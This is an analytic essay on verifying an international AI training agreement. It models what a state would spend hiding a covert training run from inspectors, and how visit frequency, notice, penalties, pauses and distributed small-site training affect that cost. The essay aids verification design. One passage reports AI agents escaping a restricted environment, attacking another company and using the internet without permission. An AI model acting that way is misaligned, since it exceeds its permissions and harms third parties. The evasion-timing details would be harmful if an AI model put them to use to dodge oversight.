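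A state that is confident inspectors won't detect its training run has no reason to pause, hide or move anything. The run continues during every visit and finishes after 97 days, whether inspectors come twice a year or every morning. The state bears only the burden that inspections place on any host, so its evasion tax is zero. The argument's first premise was that a cheater changes its behavior if it fears a visit, and this state has no reason to fear one.

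Real inspectors could be nearly this blind. Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that detecting violations takes more monitoring when a weapon is harder to tell from its civilian counterpart. Daley borrows their contrast between missile silos, which are easy to recognize, and biotechnology, where the same fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. Large computing clusters fall somewhere in between, in Daley's view, because they are conspicuous but one cluster may serve commercial products, permitted research and military programs. An inspection may also detect some violations but miss others. Counting the chips in a building, for example, could expose undeclared chips even if it missed the misuse of declared ones.

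A state that wrongly believes inspectors can recognize its covert training run will pay for precautions, even though nobody could have caught it. If it is unsure, it probably pays for some precautions. If inspectors can recognize the run but the state expects other governments to do nothing about it, the state pays nothing. The tax therefore depends on what the state expects inspectors to notice and what it expects to happen next, and frequent visits can't make up for the absence of either expectation.

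### How much a cheater would spend on hiding

Economists have studied the same choice among ordinary offenders. The usual starting point is Becker's essay *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), which assumes that people commit an offense if they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. The expected gain depends on the probability of conviction and the severity of the punishment.

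Becker concluded that large fines and a low chance of detection are the most efficient deterrent. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, showed that this can fail when offenders spend money to lower their chance of being caught, so the highest possible fine is not always best. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, complains that the theory built on Becker's idea mostly ignores what offenders do to avoid detection.

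The cheater's problem is to choose its spending on precautions, a, to make this sum as small as possible:

Expected cost of cheating = a + p(a)F

Here p(a) is the chance of detection after the cheater has spent a, and F is the penalty, which is everything the cheater would lose if caught. Both a and F are in billions of dollars, but they include losses other than money spent. Parker (2007), in *Avoidance Costs in Optimal Penalties*, points out that avoidance costs include lost opportunities for productive activity, which are hard to observe. For a covert training run, the main loss of this kind would be time.

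Suppose that p(a) = 0.5e^(−a) and F = 10. A cheater that takes no precautions then has a 50% chance of detection, and each additional $0.7 billion of precautions halves that chance. Another dollar of precautions is worth spending as long as it lowers the expected penalty by more than a dollar. The cheater stops when the two are equal:

0.5e^(−a) × 10 = 1

a = ln 5 ≈ 1.6

The cheater spends about $1.6 billion, more than the $940 million cost of the chips for the reference run. Its chance of detection falls from 50% to 10%, and its total expected cost falls from $5 billion to about $2.6 billion.

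The result changes a lot with the size of the penalty (all amounts are in billions of dollars):

| Penalty | Spending on precautions | Chance of detection | Total expected cost | Expected cost if hiding were impossible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 20% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 1.6 | 10% | 2.6 | 5 |
| 20 | 2.3 | 5% | 3.3 | 10 |
| 100 | 3.9 | 1% | 4.9 | 50 |

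With a penalty of $1 billion, even the first dollar of precautions reduces the expected penalty by only 50 cents, so the cheater spends nothing on them. Inspectors catch half of these cheaters but impose no evasion tax. With a penalty of $100 billion, they catch one cheater in a hundred, but each cheater spends $3.9 billion on precautions. The size of the tax therefore can't be inferred from the catch rate alone.

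Better inspectors don't necessarily catch more cheaters either. Suppose a careless cheater was certain to be caught, instead of having a 50% chance of escape. With a $10 billion penalty, the cheater would increase its spending to $2.3 billion, and its chance of detection would still be 10%. Doubling the penalty to $20 billion instead would have the same effect on spending but cut the chance of detection to 5%. Governments that want to know about violations as well as discourage them would therefore do better to improve the inspectors than to raise the penalty.

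The numbers are invented, and a different formula for p(a) would change the exact pattern but not the general tendency. As Sanchirico puts it, a greater penalty makes the cover-up "more imperative".

In ordinary law enforcement, Sanchirico counts the resources that offenders spend on hiding as a pure loss to society, since a company could have used them to make something useful. The parties to an AI agreement would mostly be glad to see a covert program waste its money, so they have less reason than a domestic lawmaker to keep penalties low to discourage spending on hiding.

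Sanchirico's best example of spending that follows the threat is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Early in 2000, the firm cut costs by dismissing some of the people who shredded its documents. By June 2001, its accountants on the Enron job had piles of paper that should have been shredded long before. After the firm learned that the Securities and Exchange Commission was investigating, shredding rose sharply and the deletion of electronic files rose to at least three times its usual level, according to the US government's brief to the Supreme Court. This is the prosecution's account, and the Court later overturned Andersen's conviction because of faulty jury instructions. It still fits the model well, because the firm saved money on destroying documents when nobody seemed likely to ask for them, then devoted more staff and time to the work when an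 investigation made such a request likely.

### The limit on the tax

Sanchirico argues that a rational cheater never spends more on hiding than it saves in expected penalties, because it would then do better not to hide. In the main example, the cheater spends $1.6 billion on hiding to reduce its expected penalty by $4 billion, which leaves it $2.4 billion better off than if it couldn't hide.

Being able to hide a covert training run can change whether a state cheats. If the run is worth $4 billion to a state that cannot hide it, the state complies, because cheating has an expected cost of $5 billion. Hiding lowers that expected cost to $2.6 billion, so a state that can hide the run cheats. The evasion tax makes up for only some of the deterrence lost to hiding.

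Raising the penalty adds little to the expected loss of a cheater that can hide. An increase from $10 billion to $11 billion raises that loss by only about $0.1 billion, compared with $0.5 billion for a cheater that cannot hide.

The same limit applies to a result from the adjusted Lippitz-Strait example, in which a state that was certain it could hide would still comply if hiding lowered its payoff by at least 0.335. Getting caught lowers that state's payoff by 0.8, so it would accept a loss of 0.335 to rule out detection only if its chance of being detected without precautions were at least 42%. If the chance were 30%, it would skip the precautions and expect a payoff of 0.76 from cheating, compared with 0.665 from complying.

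The 42% is also the threshold at which detection alone deters the state, because a cheater can always choose to take no precautions. Its expected cost can therefore never be higher than that of a careless cheater. If the risk of detection would not deter a rational, well-informed state from cheating without precautions, the evasion tax will not deter it either. Inspections that never catch anybody can still deter, but only if they would have a good chance of catching a careless cheater.

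An agreement could try to raise the cost of hiding by punishing concealment itself, such as falsifying computing logs. Sanchirico finds that these penalties help deter the underlying violation, up to the same limit. They give offenders a reason to hide less, but they also give those who still hide a reason to put more effort into concealing that they are hiding.

Sanchirico prefers to make hiding less effective, by designing investigations around the limits of people's memories and the difficulty of keeping a group of conspirators together. A successful liar, for instance, has to anticipate every detail an investigator might check. Sanchirico guesses that this takes at least an hour of work for every hour the investigator spends. Keeping few records also slows the work, because people forget what they agreed and have to redo things.

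With the penalty fixed at $10 billion, making hiding less effective changes the example as follows (again in billions of dollars):

| Cost of halving the chance of detection | Spending on precautions | Chance of detection | Total expected cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.35 | 1.2 | 5% | 1.7 |
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 10% | 2.6 |
| 1.4 | 1.8 | 20% | 3.8 |
| 3.5 | 0 | 50% | 5 |

The cheater in the last row incurs no evasion tax because precautions are no longer worth taking, so it risks detection. It is also the worst off of the four. An agreement designed to maximize the evasion tax would therefore stop at about the third row and deter less cheating than it could.

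### What happens after detection

The penalty in these examples depends on other governments, and governments often do little. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, raised this problem at RAND before most of today's arms control treaties existed. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), he argued that the risk of detection would not deter a potential violator unless the violator feared consequences that outweighed its gains. The same point appeared in a 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article as the question of what happens after detection.

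Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarizes the responses to a detected violation that Iklé considered. Iklé expected little from world opinion, because people forget quickly. The injured country might also hold back to protect other policies that seemed more promising than countering a violation that had already succeeded. That left military measures, which could be restorative, returning the injured country to the position it would have been in without the agreement, or punitive, going further and leaving the violator worse off than if it had never cheated.

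Iklé thought restorative measures were a weak deterrent, because a violator gains if nobody notices the violation and is no worse off than before if somebody does: "heads you lose, tails we're even". Punitive measures would deter more, but they require the injured country to spend more on defense and risk a more intense arms race.

The most obvious response to a covert training run is for the other parties to resume their own training, as the countries in Gan's model do. The cheater then loses whatever it was gaining from the agreement, but it may keep its head start. If it has already finished and copied the model, the other parties can't easily take the model away. Daley writes that detection at that stage provides "information, not a warning". To make a stronger response more likely, Daley wants the parties to agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and on the consequences,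 such as tougher inspections or suspended access to each other's markets.

Looking back over four decades, Roberts found few cases in which anyone had brought a violator back into compliance without a change in its government. Countries had little interest in punishing violations that did not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments did little about North Korea's nuclear program, and East Asian governments did little about Iraq's weapons. Some American allies doubted Washington's evidence, and Roberts adds that they must have found arguing about it more convenient than acting on it. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank skeptical of arms control, goes further and claims that Washington typically protects the arms control process by not acting on violations.

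There are exceptions. Robert Gallucci, who negotiated with North Korea for the United States in the 1990s, said sanctions were instrumental in getting North Korean leaders to make the decisions Washington wanted. A covert attempt to build the world's most capable AI might also alarm more governments than a regional weapons program.

If a cheater expects a $10 billion penalty to follow only one detection in ten, it will treat the penalty as $1 billion. In the example, it then spends nothing on hiding, and inspectors find its training run half the time. Weak enforcement would thus produce more discoveries than strong enforcement. A series of discoveries could mean that cheaters no longer fear the penalty.

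### Cheaters who misjudge the inspectors

So far, we have assumed that the cheater knows exactly what inspectors can do. A real cheater would have to guess. Inspectors whose abilities are in doubt can still impose a substantial tax, unless the doubt is too great. In the main example, a cheater that sees a 50% chance that the inspectors can't recognize anything spends about $0.9 billion, more than half of what it would spend if it were sure of their abilities. If it sees a 20% chance or less that they can recognize anything, it spends nothing.

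The tax can also exceed this limit when the cheater overestimates the chance of detection. Suppose a cheater would have a 10% chance of being caught without precautions but believes the chance is 50%. It spends $1.6 billion on precautions that reduce its expected penalty by only $0.8 billion. Its true expected cost is $1.8 billion, compared with $1 billion without precautions. In this case the tax adds to deterrence instead of only restoring part of the deterrence that hiding removed.

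Lie detectors show that a bluff of this kind can work on people. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) found the evidence for using polygraphs in security screening "scanty and scientifically weak". Yet *The Truth About The Lie Detector*, a history in the magazine Invention & Technology, reports that the machine draws confessions from hardened criminals even though a child can learn to beat it.

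Some taxpayers also seem to react to inspections without calculating the odds. Bergolo, Ceni and colleagues (2017), in *Tax Audits as Scarecrows*, ran a large field experiment in Uruguay with messages about tax audits. Their results fit the idea that such messages frighten people into neglecting how likely an audit is, so audits may deter evasion through fear.

A government planning a covert training run would be harder to fool than a nervous suspect or taxpayer. Its diplomats would have negotiated the inspection procedures, its engineers would know what the equipment can measure, and its officials would watch the inspectors on every visit. Lippitz and Strait note that a state may commit a small violation to test the other side's monitoring and willingness to respond. If nothing happened, the state would probably take the inspectors less seriously and spend less on precautions next time.

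However, the officials who make a government's decisions can have different interests from the state. An official responsible for keeping a program secret might face ruin if it were exposed, while the state pays for the precautions, so that official has good reason to be too careful. How common this is among covert programs is an empirical question that cannot be settled with the model.

Cheaters can also underestimate inspectors. A cheater that thinks its chance of detection is 5% when it is really 50% takes no precautions, and inspectors catch it half the time. Keeping their abilities secret therefore helps inspectors catch overconfident cheaters. Demonstrating those abilities makes cheaters spend more on hiding and may deter some from cheating, but it can also help the rest work out what to hide.

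Daley's proposal for testing verification methods might reduce this conflict. The parties would agree in advance on the kinds of cheating to test for, and a panel that both sides trusted would run the more sensitive tests. The panel would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions, including how uncertain they were. Daley wants to stop opponents of an agreement from exaggerating technical doubts, but the published results would also give a potential cheater a reason to take inspectors seriously, or to ignore them if the tests went badly.

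## Compute time lost when a run is paused

If a cheater takes the inspectors seriously, the simplest thing it can lose is training time. Suppose that it stops a covert training run for each visit and resumes from a checkpoint afterward. Let n be the number of visits a site gets per year, and D the number of days of training that each visit costs. D includes stopping, the visit itself, restarting, and repeating any work done since the last checkpoint. Then, approximately:

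Share of time lost = nD ÷ 365

Length of the run = length without inspections ÷ (1 − share of time lost)

With D set at three days, the 97-day reference run changes as follows:

2 visits a year: 2 × 3 ÷ 365 ≈ 1.6%, so 97 days become about 99

12 visits a year: 12 × 3 ÷ 365 ≈ 9.9%, so 97 days become about 108

If every visit revealed the reference run, two random visits a year would give inspectors about a 41% chance of catching it, close to the 42% needed for deterrence in an earlier example. A cheater that pauses its run may therefore lose less than two days of compute time, even under a schedule that works well for detection.

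These figures are averages, and many cheaters would lose less time. If visits fall on random days at an average of two a year, 59% of reference runs would finish without a visit and lose no time. At 12 visits a year, only 4% would. Shorter runs are more likely to avoid a visit. A run of 3 × 10^25 operations, which takes 29 days on the same chips, would have a 39% chance of finishing without one at 12 visits a year.

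Pauses alone cannot produce the very large delays some people hope for. To double the length of the reference run, inspectors would have to pause it for half the year, which would take 61 three-day visits. Scher and Thiergart's hundredfold slowdown would require inspectors to keep the chips idle 99% of the time.

### How long a stop lasts

Three days is an assumption, since there are no records of how long a covert run would have to stop for an inspection. The result is roughly proportional to D:

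| Days lost per visit (D) | Time lost with 2 visits a year | Time lost with 12 visits a year | Length of the reference run with 12 visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 0.8% | 98 days |
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.3% | 100 days |
| 3 | 1.6% | 9.9% | 108 days |
| 7 | 3.8% | 23% | 126 days |
| 14 | 7.7% | 46% | 180 days |

The last row is too high when visits fall on random dates, because a second visit would sometimes begin during a stop already under way. With 12 visits, counting the overlapping days only once lowers the loss from 46% to about 37% and shortens the run to 154 days. The correction is tiny for stops of three days or less.

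The technical parts of D are short. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, the system that the Chinese company ByteDance uses to keep large training runs going. In tests on 16,384 chips, restarting a job took about 13 minutes if the system set everything up from scratch, and about one minute if it reused the existing setup. Repeating the training done since the last checkpoint adds at most 30 minutes if developers save a checkpoint every 30 minutes, and ByteRobust can save one after every batch while slowing training by less than 1%.

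Less than an hour of the assumed three days is therefore technically unavoidable. The run stays paused the rest of the time because inspectors are on site, are about to arrive, or might come back. The people who write the inspection rules have some control over how long that lasts. A chip count that takes an afternoon would put the cheater near the top of the table, while one as long as the IAEA's full inventories of nuclear plants, which often took more than a week, would put it near the bottom.

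The formula also assumes that a pause is enough to get through a visit. That may be true if inspectors look only at what the chips are doing on the day. If they can check reliable logs of the previous months, the chip-hours used for covert training will still be unaccounted for, and the cheater will have lost three days without removing the risk of detection.

### Runs that span several sites

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, describes training the largest, Gemini Ultra, across several data centers, with the chips at all the sites working in step. In such a run, a stop at one site leaves the others idle.

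Suppose that the reference run spans ten sites, each site gets two visits a year, and a visit to any of them stops the whole run for three days:

10 × 2 × 3 ÷ 365 ≈ 16%, so 97 days become about 116

Visits to different sites would sometimes overlap, which reduces the loss to about 15%. That is still nine times the loss for a run at a single site under the same schedule. This helps inspectors, because a cheater that splits its run among more sites exposes it to more visits, even if each site is inspected no more often.

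A loss of 16% is close to the worst case for a run on ten sites. If the other nine sites could keep training during an inspection, the run would lose only the inspected site's share of the work, and the total loss would be about 1.6%. Researchers have built training systems that tolerate missing machines, but Wan and colleagues say that these work only with certain ways of dividing up a model. The true loss could be anywhere between 1.6% and 16%.

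### Announced dates, notice and surprise

So far only the number of visits has mattered. The amount of warning matters too, and it affects pausing in a slightly unexpected way.

With two visits a year on fixed dates six months apart, a cheater could fit the whole reference run between visits and lose no compute time. With 12 visits a year on fixed dates, the run would have to cross three of them and lose nine days, compared with an average of 10.6 days if the dates were random.

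Even those nine days overstate the loss, because a developer can use part of a visit it knows about in advance for maintenance that would have stopped the run anyway. Ordinary developers already combine interruptions in this way. Over three months, Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 times that ByteDance's engineers deliberately stopped a job to change its code or data. ByteDance's ByteRobust system can hold such changes until a fault stops the job, so that the job stops once instead of twice.

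When random visits come with notice, the run continues at full speed between announcements, so the time lost is nD. Shortening the notice period makes little difference to this loss if the run can stop within minutes, since it can then stop in time with either two weeks' notice or 12 hours'. Short notice is more useful against precautions that take longer to carry out than a pause.

If inspectors arrive without notice and can reach the racks before the cheater can react, the cheater can't rely on pausing the run. It has to train every day as if inspectors might walk in, so any resulting slowdown applies on all 97 days. Making twelve visits a year instead of two would therefore hardly change the time lost.

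OpenAI checks its most capable models for dangerous behavior whenever they use tools. This precaution has nothing to do with inspections, but it similarly takes up computing power whether or not anything goes wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the amount at roughly 20% of the computing power being monitored.

Nobody knows how much constant precautions would slow a covert run. If the figure were 10%, the schedules would compare like this for the reference run, with D at three days:

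| Schedule | Delay with 2 visits a year | Delay with 12 visits a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dates announced far in advance | None | 9 days, less any maintenance done meanwhile |
| Random dates with notice | 1.6 days on average | 10.6 days on average |
| Random dates without notice | 10.8 days | 10.8 days |

An inspectorate with a small budget would therefore delay covert training much more with a few inspections without any warning than with a few announced ones. This difference could disappear if the budget were large.

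Surprise inspections can be too rare to make a cheater take precautions. At an average of one visit a year, the chance that inspectors come during the reference run is only 23%. Even if a visit were certain to expose the run, a rational cheater would not accept precautions whose burden exceeded 23% of the penalty. It would train at full speed and risk being caught. At 12 visits a year, the chance of a visit during the run is 96%, and almost any precaution less burdensome than the full penalty is worth taking. The frequency of visits therefore has a large effect on whether the cheater takes constant precautions, but little effect on how burdensome those precautions are.

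Complete surprise is also hard to arrange between countries. The MIRI draft's suggested standard allows up to 12 hours for the journey from an international airport, and the host country controls the border. Inspectors who live near the data centers could arrive with much less warning, but a treaty would have to provide for them.

### Why no period after a visit should be safe

Even when inspection dates are random, a cheater can sometimes work out that no more visits are coming. Suppose an agreement allows exactly two visits a year to each site, on dates drawn at random. After the second visit, the site can't be inspected again until the next year. On average, 122 days of the year remain, and there is a 54% chance that at least 97 remain, which is enough for the entire reference run.

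Inspecting once a month, on a random day, has the same weakness on a smaller scale. After each visit, the operator knows that no inspector will come for the rest of the month. This is true on about half of all days.

The solution is to give every day the same chance of a visit, whatever happened before. For an average of 12 visits a year, that chance is 12 ÷ 365, or about 3.3%. The probability that no inspector comes in the next k days is then:

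(1 − 0.033)^k

The chance of no visit in 30 days is about 37%, so the chance of at least one is about 63%. The process is memoryless, meaning that this chance is the same the morning after a visit as after three months without one. A cheater therefore cannot relax after the inspectors leave, and a visit never becomes overdue.

Predictability matters most for visits without notice, since a cheater that always gets a warning has less need to predict them. Under a memoryless schedule, where the chance of a visit is the same every day, the cheater has to keep up its precautions all the time. Under a monthly quota, it could drop them after the month's last visit, or about half the time, and would lose only about half as much speed. This is similar to von Stengel's result that a state facing a well-chosen random schedule complies as long as any visits remain, which is always the case when the daily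 chance is constant.

The disadvantage is that no one can predict the number of visits. At an average of two a year, a site would get no visits in 14% of years and five or more in about 5%. Governments like to know what they are agreeing to, so the MIRI draft caps challenge inspections at 20 a year per country.

A fixed number of inspections per year can give each site a nearly constant chance of a visit if the inspections are spread over many sites. Suppose a country has 100 declared data centers and accepts 200 random visits a year, with every site included in each draw, even one inspected the day before. A site's operators could learn almost nothing from past visits about when the next one would come. They could infer much from the quota only near the end of the year, when few of the 200 visits remained.

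### Training runs already stop all the time

Pauses for inspection might not worry engineers who train large models, because their runs already stop often. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model, released in 2024, on 16,384 H100 chips for 54 days. Wan and colleagues cite Meta's report of a hardware failure about every 2.78 hours at that scale, which works out to about 466 failures over the run. ByteDance's system dealt with fewer incidents, 175 in a three-month run on 9,600 chips, or about two a day.

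If failures increase in proportion to the number of chips, the reference run would stop about 600 times at ByteDance's failure rate and about 1,500 times at Meta's. Twelve inspections a year would add about three more stops.

Developers have also become good at recovering from interruptions. Google reported in *Gemini* that the "goodput" of its largest training job, meaning the share of time spent on useful new work, had risen from 85% to 97%. Wan and colleagues measured up to 97% for ByteDance's three-month run in 2025. Google's gain of 12 percentage points is larger than the total loss from 12 three-day inspections a year. A covert project could in principle benefit from the same improvements, but so could developers who comply with the agreement, and inspections would still make the covert project slower than it could have been.

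The records show that pausing a run does not damage the model. Wan and colleagues report a job on 1,000 chips that ran in 28 separate stretches over ten days while the model's errors kept falling. The estimate of D therefore doesn't need to allow for lost quality.

A planned stop could even be easier to recover from than a fault. Much of the work after a fault is finding out what went wrong, and a cheater that pauses for an inspection already knows why the run stopped. At ByteDance, finding the cause usually took between 2 and 15 minutes if the failure produced a clear error message. One job that froze without explanation took more than an hour and a half to diagnose, and a chip that was silently making arithmetic errors took more than eight hours of testing to find.

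A run can stop many times and still lose little time. If ByteDance's run was productive 97% of the time for 90 days, it lost 2.7 days to 175 incidents, or about 22 minutes each. One three-day inspection would lose as much time as 195 of those incidents. The formula is correct for both kinds of stop, with a different value of D for each.

The methods that greatly reduced the time lost to faults do not shorten an inspection, which can stop the whole building. Most faults affect only one or two machines, so ByteRobust replaces those and resumes. For a job on 1,024 machines, Wan and colleagues found that four spares were enough in 99% of cases.

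When one of ByteDance's jobs crashes, nobody has to hide the fault. The checkpoints, logs and error messages stay where they are, and the engineers can restart the job as soon as they have solved the problem. Fault records are therefore good evidence of how quickly a run can restart once its owner is ready, but not of how long a cheater would wait before it felt safe enough to restart.

### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

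OpenAI's two training pauses in 2026 are better examples of stops that end only when people are satisfied. In July, AI agents that the company was testing escaped their restricted environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) dates this pause to late July.

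Some jobs stayed paused after the two weeks ended. Staff reviewed each job separately to decide whether it could safely resume. On August 18, a significant number were still on hold, as was the largest reinforcement learning run OpenAI had planned. The company wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays" to its research, but gave no figure.

The second pause followed an incident on September 20, in which an agent without permission to use the internet sent questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI suspended training of its most capable models and resumed on October 1, as BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports. During the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their environments, and fixed the flaws the agents found.

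That pause lasted 11 days. In the middle of the 97-day reference run, it would have extended the run to 108 days, about as much as 12 three-day inspections a year would. Restarting a large job takes minutes at ByteDance, so nearly all of the 11 days must have gone into checking and repairs. A covert project that had to check that it was safe before resuming could also be stopped for much longer than its engineers would need to restart the job.

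The loss was greater for the run in which the incident occurred. According to 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI decided to start a new run with more safeguards rather than resume that one. A checkpoint preserves work only if the developer is willing to resume from it. OpenAI abandoned the run because of the model's behavior, which would not normally be a concern after an inspection, so this loss is weak evidence of how much compute time inspectors could cause a developer to lose.

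OpenAI also had advantages that a covert project would lack. It could announce the pause, explain it and take as long as it liked, while ChatGPT kept running as usual. Together, the two pauses took about 25 days in less than three months, about as much time as eight three-day inspections in the same period. OpenAI accepted that delay voluntarily while competing with other companies, so a government that badly wanted a secret model would probably accept it too.

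## Idle chips, extra sites and engineering work

Pausing a run delays it and also costs money, because the chips lose value whether or not they are working. If the owner expects to use the reference run's $940 million of chips for four years, each idle day wastes about $640,000. The 11 days lost to monthly three-day visits would cost about $7 million, less than 1% of the chips' price.

Owners tend to retire chips that still work, so leaving a chip idle for 11 days doesn't make it last 11 days longer. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli 2026) gives the example of Google Cloud, which shut down its last P100 chips in September 2026, nine years after their launch. Few chips wear out before then. Operators at one American research cluster physically replaced less than 1% of their H100s a year.

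### What an idle day costs in 2026

Four years is only one possible lifespan. Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, reports that the largest cloud companies used to spread the cost of a server over three or four years and now use five or six. In early 2025, Amazon cut its figure from six years to five for some equipment because AI technology was moving faster, while Meta raised its figure to five and a half. An idle day for the reference run costs about $860,000 with a three-year life and $430,000 with a six-year life.

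The owner has also paid for a building, electrical equipment and probably a loan. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, estimate a site's power needs by roughly doubling the chips' rated power to cover the rest of the servers, then adding about 10% for cooling and other losses. For 30,000 H100s, this gives 47 megawatts. At the construction cost they cite, $11.7 million per megawatt, the data center would cost about $550 million. The other costs of a day are then:

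- **Building:** about $200,000, using the yearly charge of 13% with which the research group Epoch AI covers both construction and financing.
- **Interest on the chips:** $150,000 to $260,000. Nishball, Cheang and Fong (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Debt Backstop Unleashes the AI Project Trinity*, report that the cloud company CoreWeave paid 5.9% on a loan backed by Meta, and about 10% on unsecured bonds.
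- **Electricity:** up to $94,000 at average American industrial prices, though paused chips use less.

Including the chips, the total is about $1.1 million a day. A covert project would probably need state money instead of loans, because lenders want to see a long contract with a creditworthy customer. The state would still be giving up other uses of the money.

Published estimates of the full cost of owning H100s fall on either side of that figure. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K2.5/K2.6/K2.7-Code 1T · Performance per Dollar* gives a lower one, $1.17 per chip-hour in July 2026. Epoch AI's earlier model of an H100 data center gives a higher one, $10.8 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment. Rents are higher still. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, even though better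 chips were on sale.

| How to price the idle chips | One day | 11 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chips only, six-year life | $0.43 million | $5 million |
| Chips only, four-year life | $0.64 million | $7 million |
| Full cost of ownership (SemiAnalysis) | $0.84 million | $9 million |
| Full cost of ownership (Epoch AI) | $1.26 million | $14 million |
| Rent in March 2026 | $1.69 million | $19 million |

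The right row depends on what the chips would otherwise be doing. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) distinguishes what a company paid for a chip from what the chip will earn in the company's own business, what a buyer would pay for it today, and what the same capability would cost new. A government that could have rented the chips out loses the rent. If it bought them only for the covert run, the loss depends on how badly it wants the model soon, which no market price measures.

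Newer hardware lowers most of these figures. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as the H100 did at its 2025 price, so chips with the reference run's computing power might now cost around $400 million instead of $940 million. On the slightly older GB200, an idle day would cost about $590,000, including power and buildings, based on SemiAnalysis' figures.

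Even the highest cost in the table is only 2% of the original price of the chips, and $19 million would matter little to a state prepared to spend billions on evading verification.

It might care more about the 11-day delay. To finish on day 97 despite monthly visits, it would need about 11% more computing power, or 3,300 extra chips costing $103 million. Avoiding the delay therefore costs about 15 times as much as letting the chips sit idle. A rich government could still easily afford this, and it would own the extra chips afterward.

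### A standby site

The bill grows much faster if the state wants a second data center that can take over when the first is unavailable. The chips alone for a standby site of equal size would cost another $940 million. Epoch AI estimates that each gigawatt of server power requires $30 billion of computing hardware and $14 billion of buildings, electrical equipment, land and other items. The reference run's servers need about 43 megawatts, so the whole standby site would cost roughly $1.9 billion, including chips.

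Running the standby site would be cheap compared with building it. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts annual operating costs at $0.9 billion for a one-gigawatt site that cost $38 billion to build. At the same ratio, the standby site would cost at most about $40 million a year to run, and less while its chips were off.

If the standby site only saved the 11 days lost to monthly visits, the state would pay about $85 million in chips for each day saved. It would do far better to use both sites from the start. If all 60,000 chips worked together efficiently, they would train twice as fast as one site alone and could finish the reference run in 49 days.

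A second site makes sense only if pausing doesn't protect the first one, for example because inspectors can check reliable logs of the previous months. The state then needs computing power that the inspectors never see, and it can't use its declared chips for this without leaving a gap in the count. It would therefore have to spend the $940 million to do a covert run at all.

Money may not be enough to get the chips, either. When SemiAnalysis described the shortage in early 2026, customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. An agreement that tracked new chips and located most of the old ones, as Plan A expects, would leave a covert buyer with few sellers. It would also make the chips hard to resell or rent out afterward, despite the high rents for old H100s, if the owner couldn't explain where they came from.

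### Many small sites

A state could instead divide the work among sites that are each too small to need registration. MIRI has studied how efficient this kind of training would be, because its draft agreement originally required registration only for clusters with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) summarizes the work. The work consisted of a review of published experiments in distributed training and a simulator that extrapolates the efficiency measured in those experiments to runs larger than anyone has tried.

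MIRI concluded that the draft also needed a limit on memory. Under the revised wording, owners must register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-speed memory, the amount in 16 H100s. The April summary finds that this limit nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the cheater to use five times as many sites. The full study, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), followed in May. It again finds that the cheater needs about five times as many sites for equal model quality, but puts the extra cost of a run of 10^25 operations at only about 50%.

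Both estimates measure the effect of a registration rule, with no inspections involved. The rule changes how large a site can be before its owner has to report it, and the simulator calculates the cost of staying below that size. Neither publication estimates the tax from random inspections, so "nearly doubles" is not a measure of that tax.

However, inspections and registration affect each other. If random inspections are good at finding covert training at registered sites, a cheater has a reason to use unregistered ones, and the registration rule helps determine how much that costs.

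The extra cost is considerable for a run as large as the reference run. Rahman estimates that 10^26 operations at small sites, given up to about two years, would take about 75,000 H100s and $3.8 billion of hardware, including servers and networking. At the same price per chip, the reference run's 30,000 chips would cost about $1.5 billion.

The cheater would also get a worse model for its money. A small site has little memory, so the model has to be smaller than would be ideal for so much training, and much of the extra training is wasted. By Rahman's measure, the model would be only as good as one trained in one place with about 2.1 × 10^25 operations, which the reference run's chips could do in 20 days. Rahman considers the measure too harsh when a model is only moderately smaller than ideal, because developers often choose smaller models that are cheaper to use, but this model would be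 far outside that range.

Smaller runs are a different matter:

| Size of the run (operations) | Hardware cost at small sites |
| --- | --- |
| 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 10^25 | $31 million |
| 10^26 | $3.8 billion |

The training run in the third row is ten times as large as the one in the second and costs more than a hundred times as much. The first row is the limit in MIRI's draft. Almost any government could afford a minor violation of that limit by splitting work among small sites, but matching the leading developers this way would be expensive.

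The highest of these estimates are shaky. The largest published run of this kind used 4.8 × 10^23 operations, about 1/200 as many as the reference run. Rahman fitted the main efficiency factors to experiments with at most 16 copies of a model training in parallel, then extrapolated to up to 250 times that number. Several assumptions also favor the cheater, including plentiful fresh training data and a willingness to keep the operation going for years, even though each additional month gives others more time to discover it.

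### Secrecy and staff

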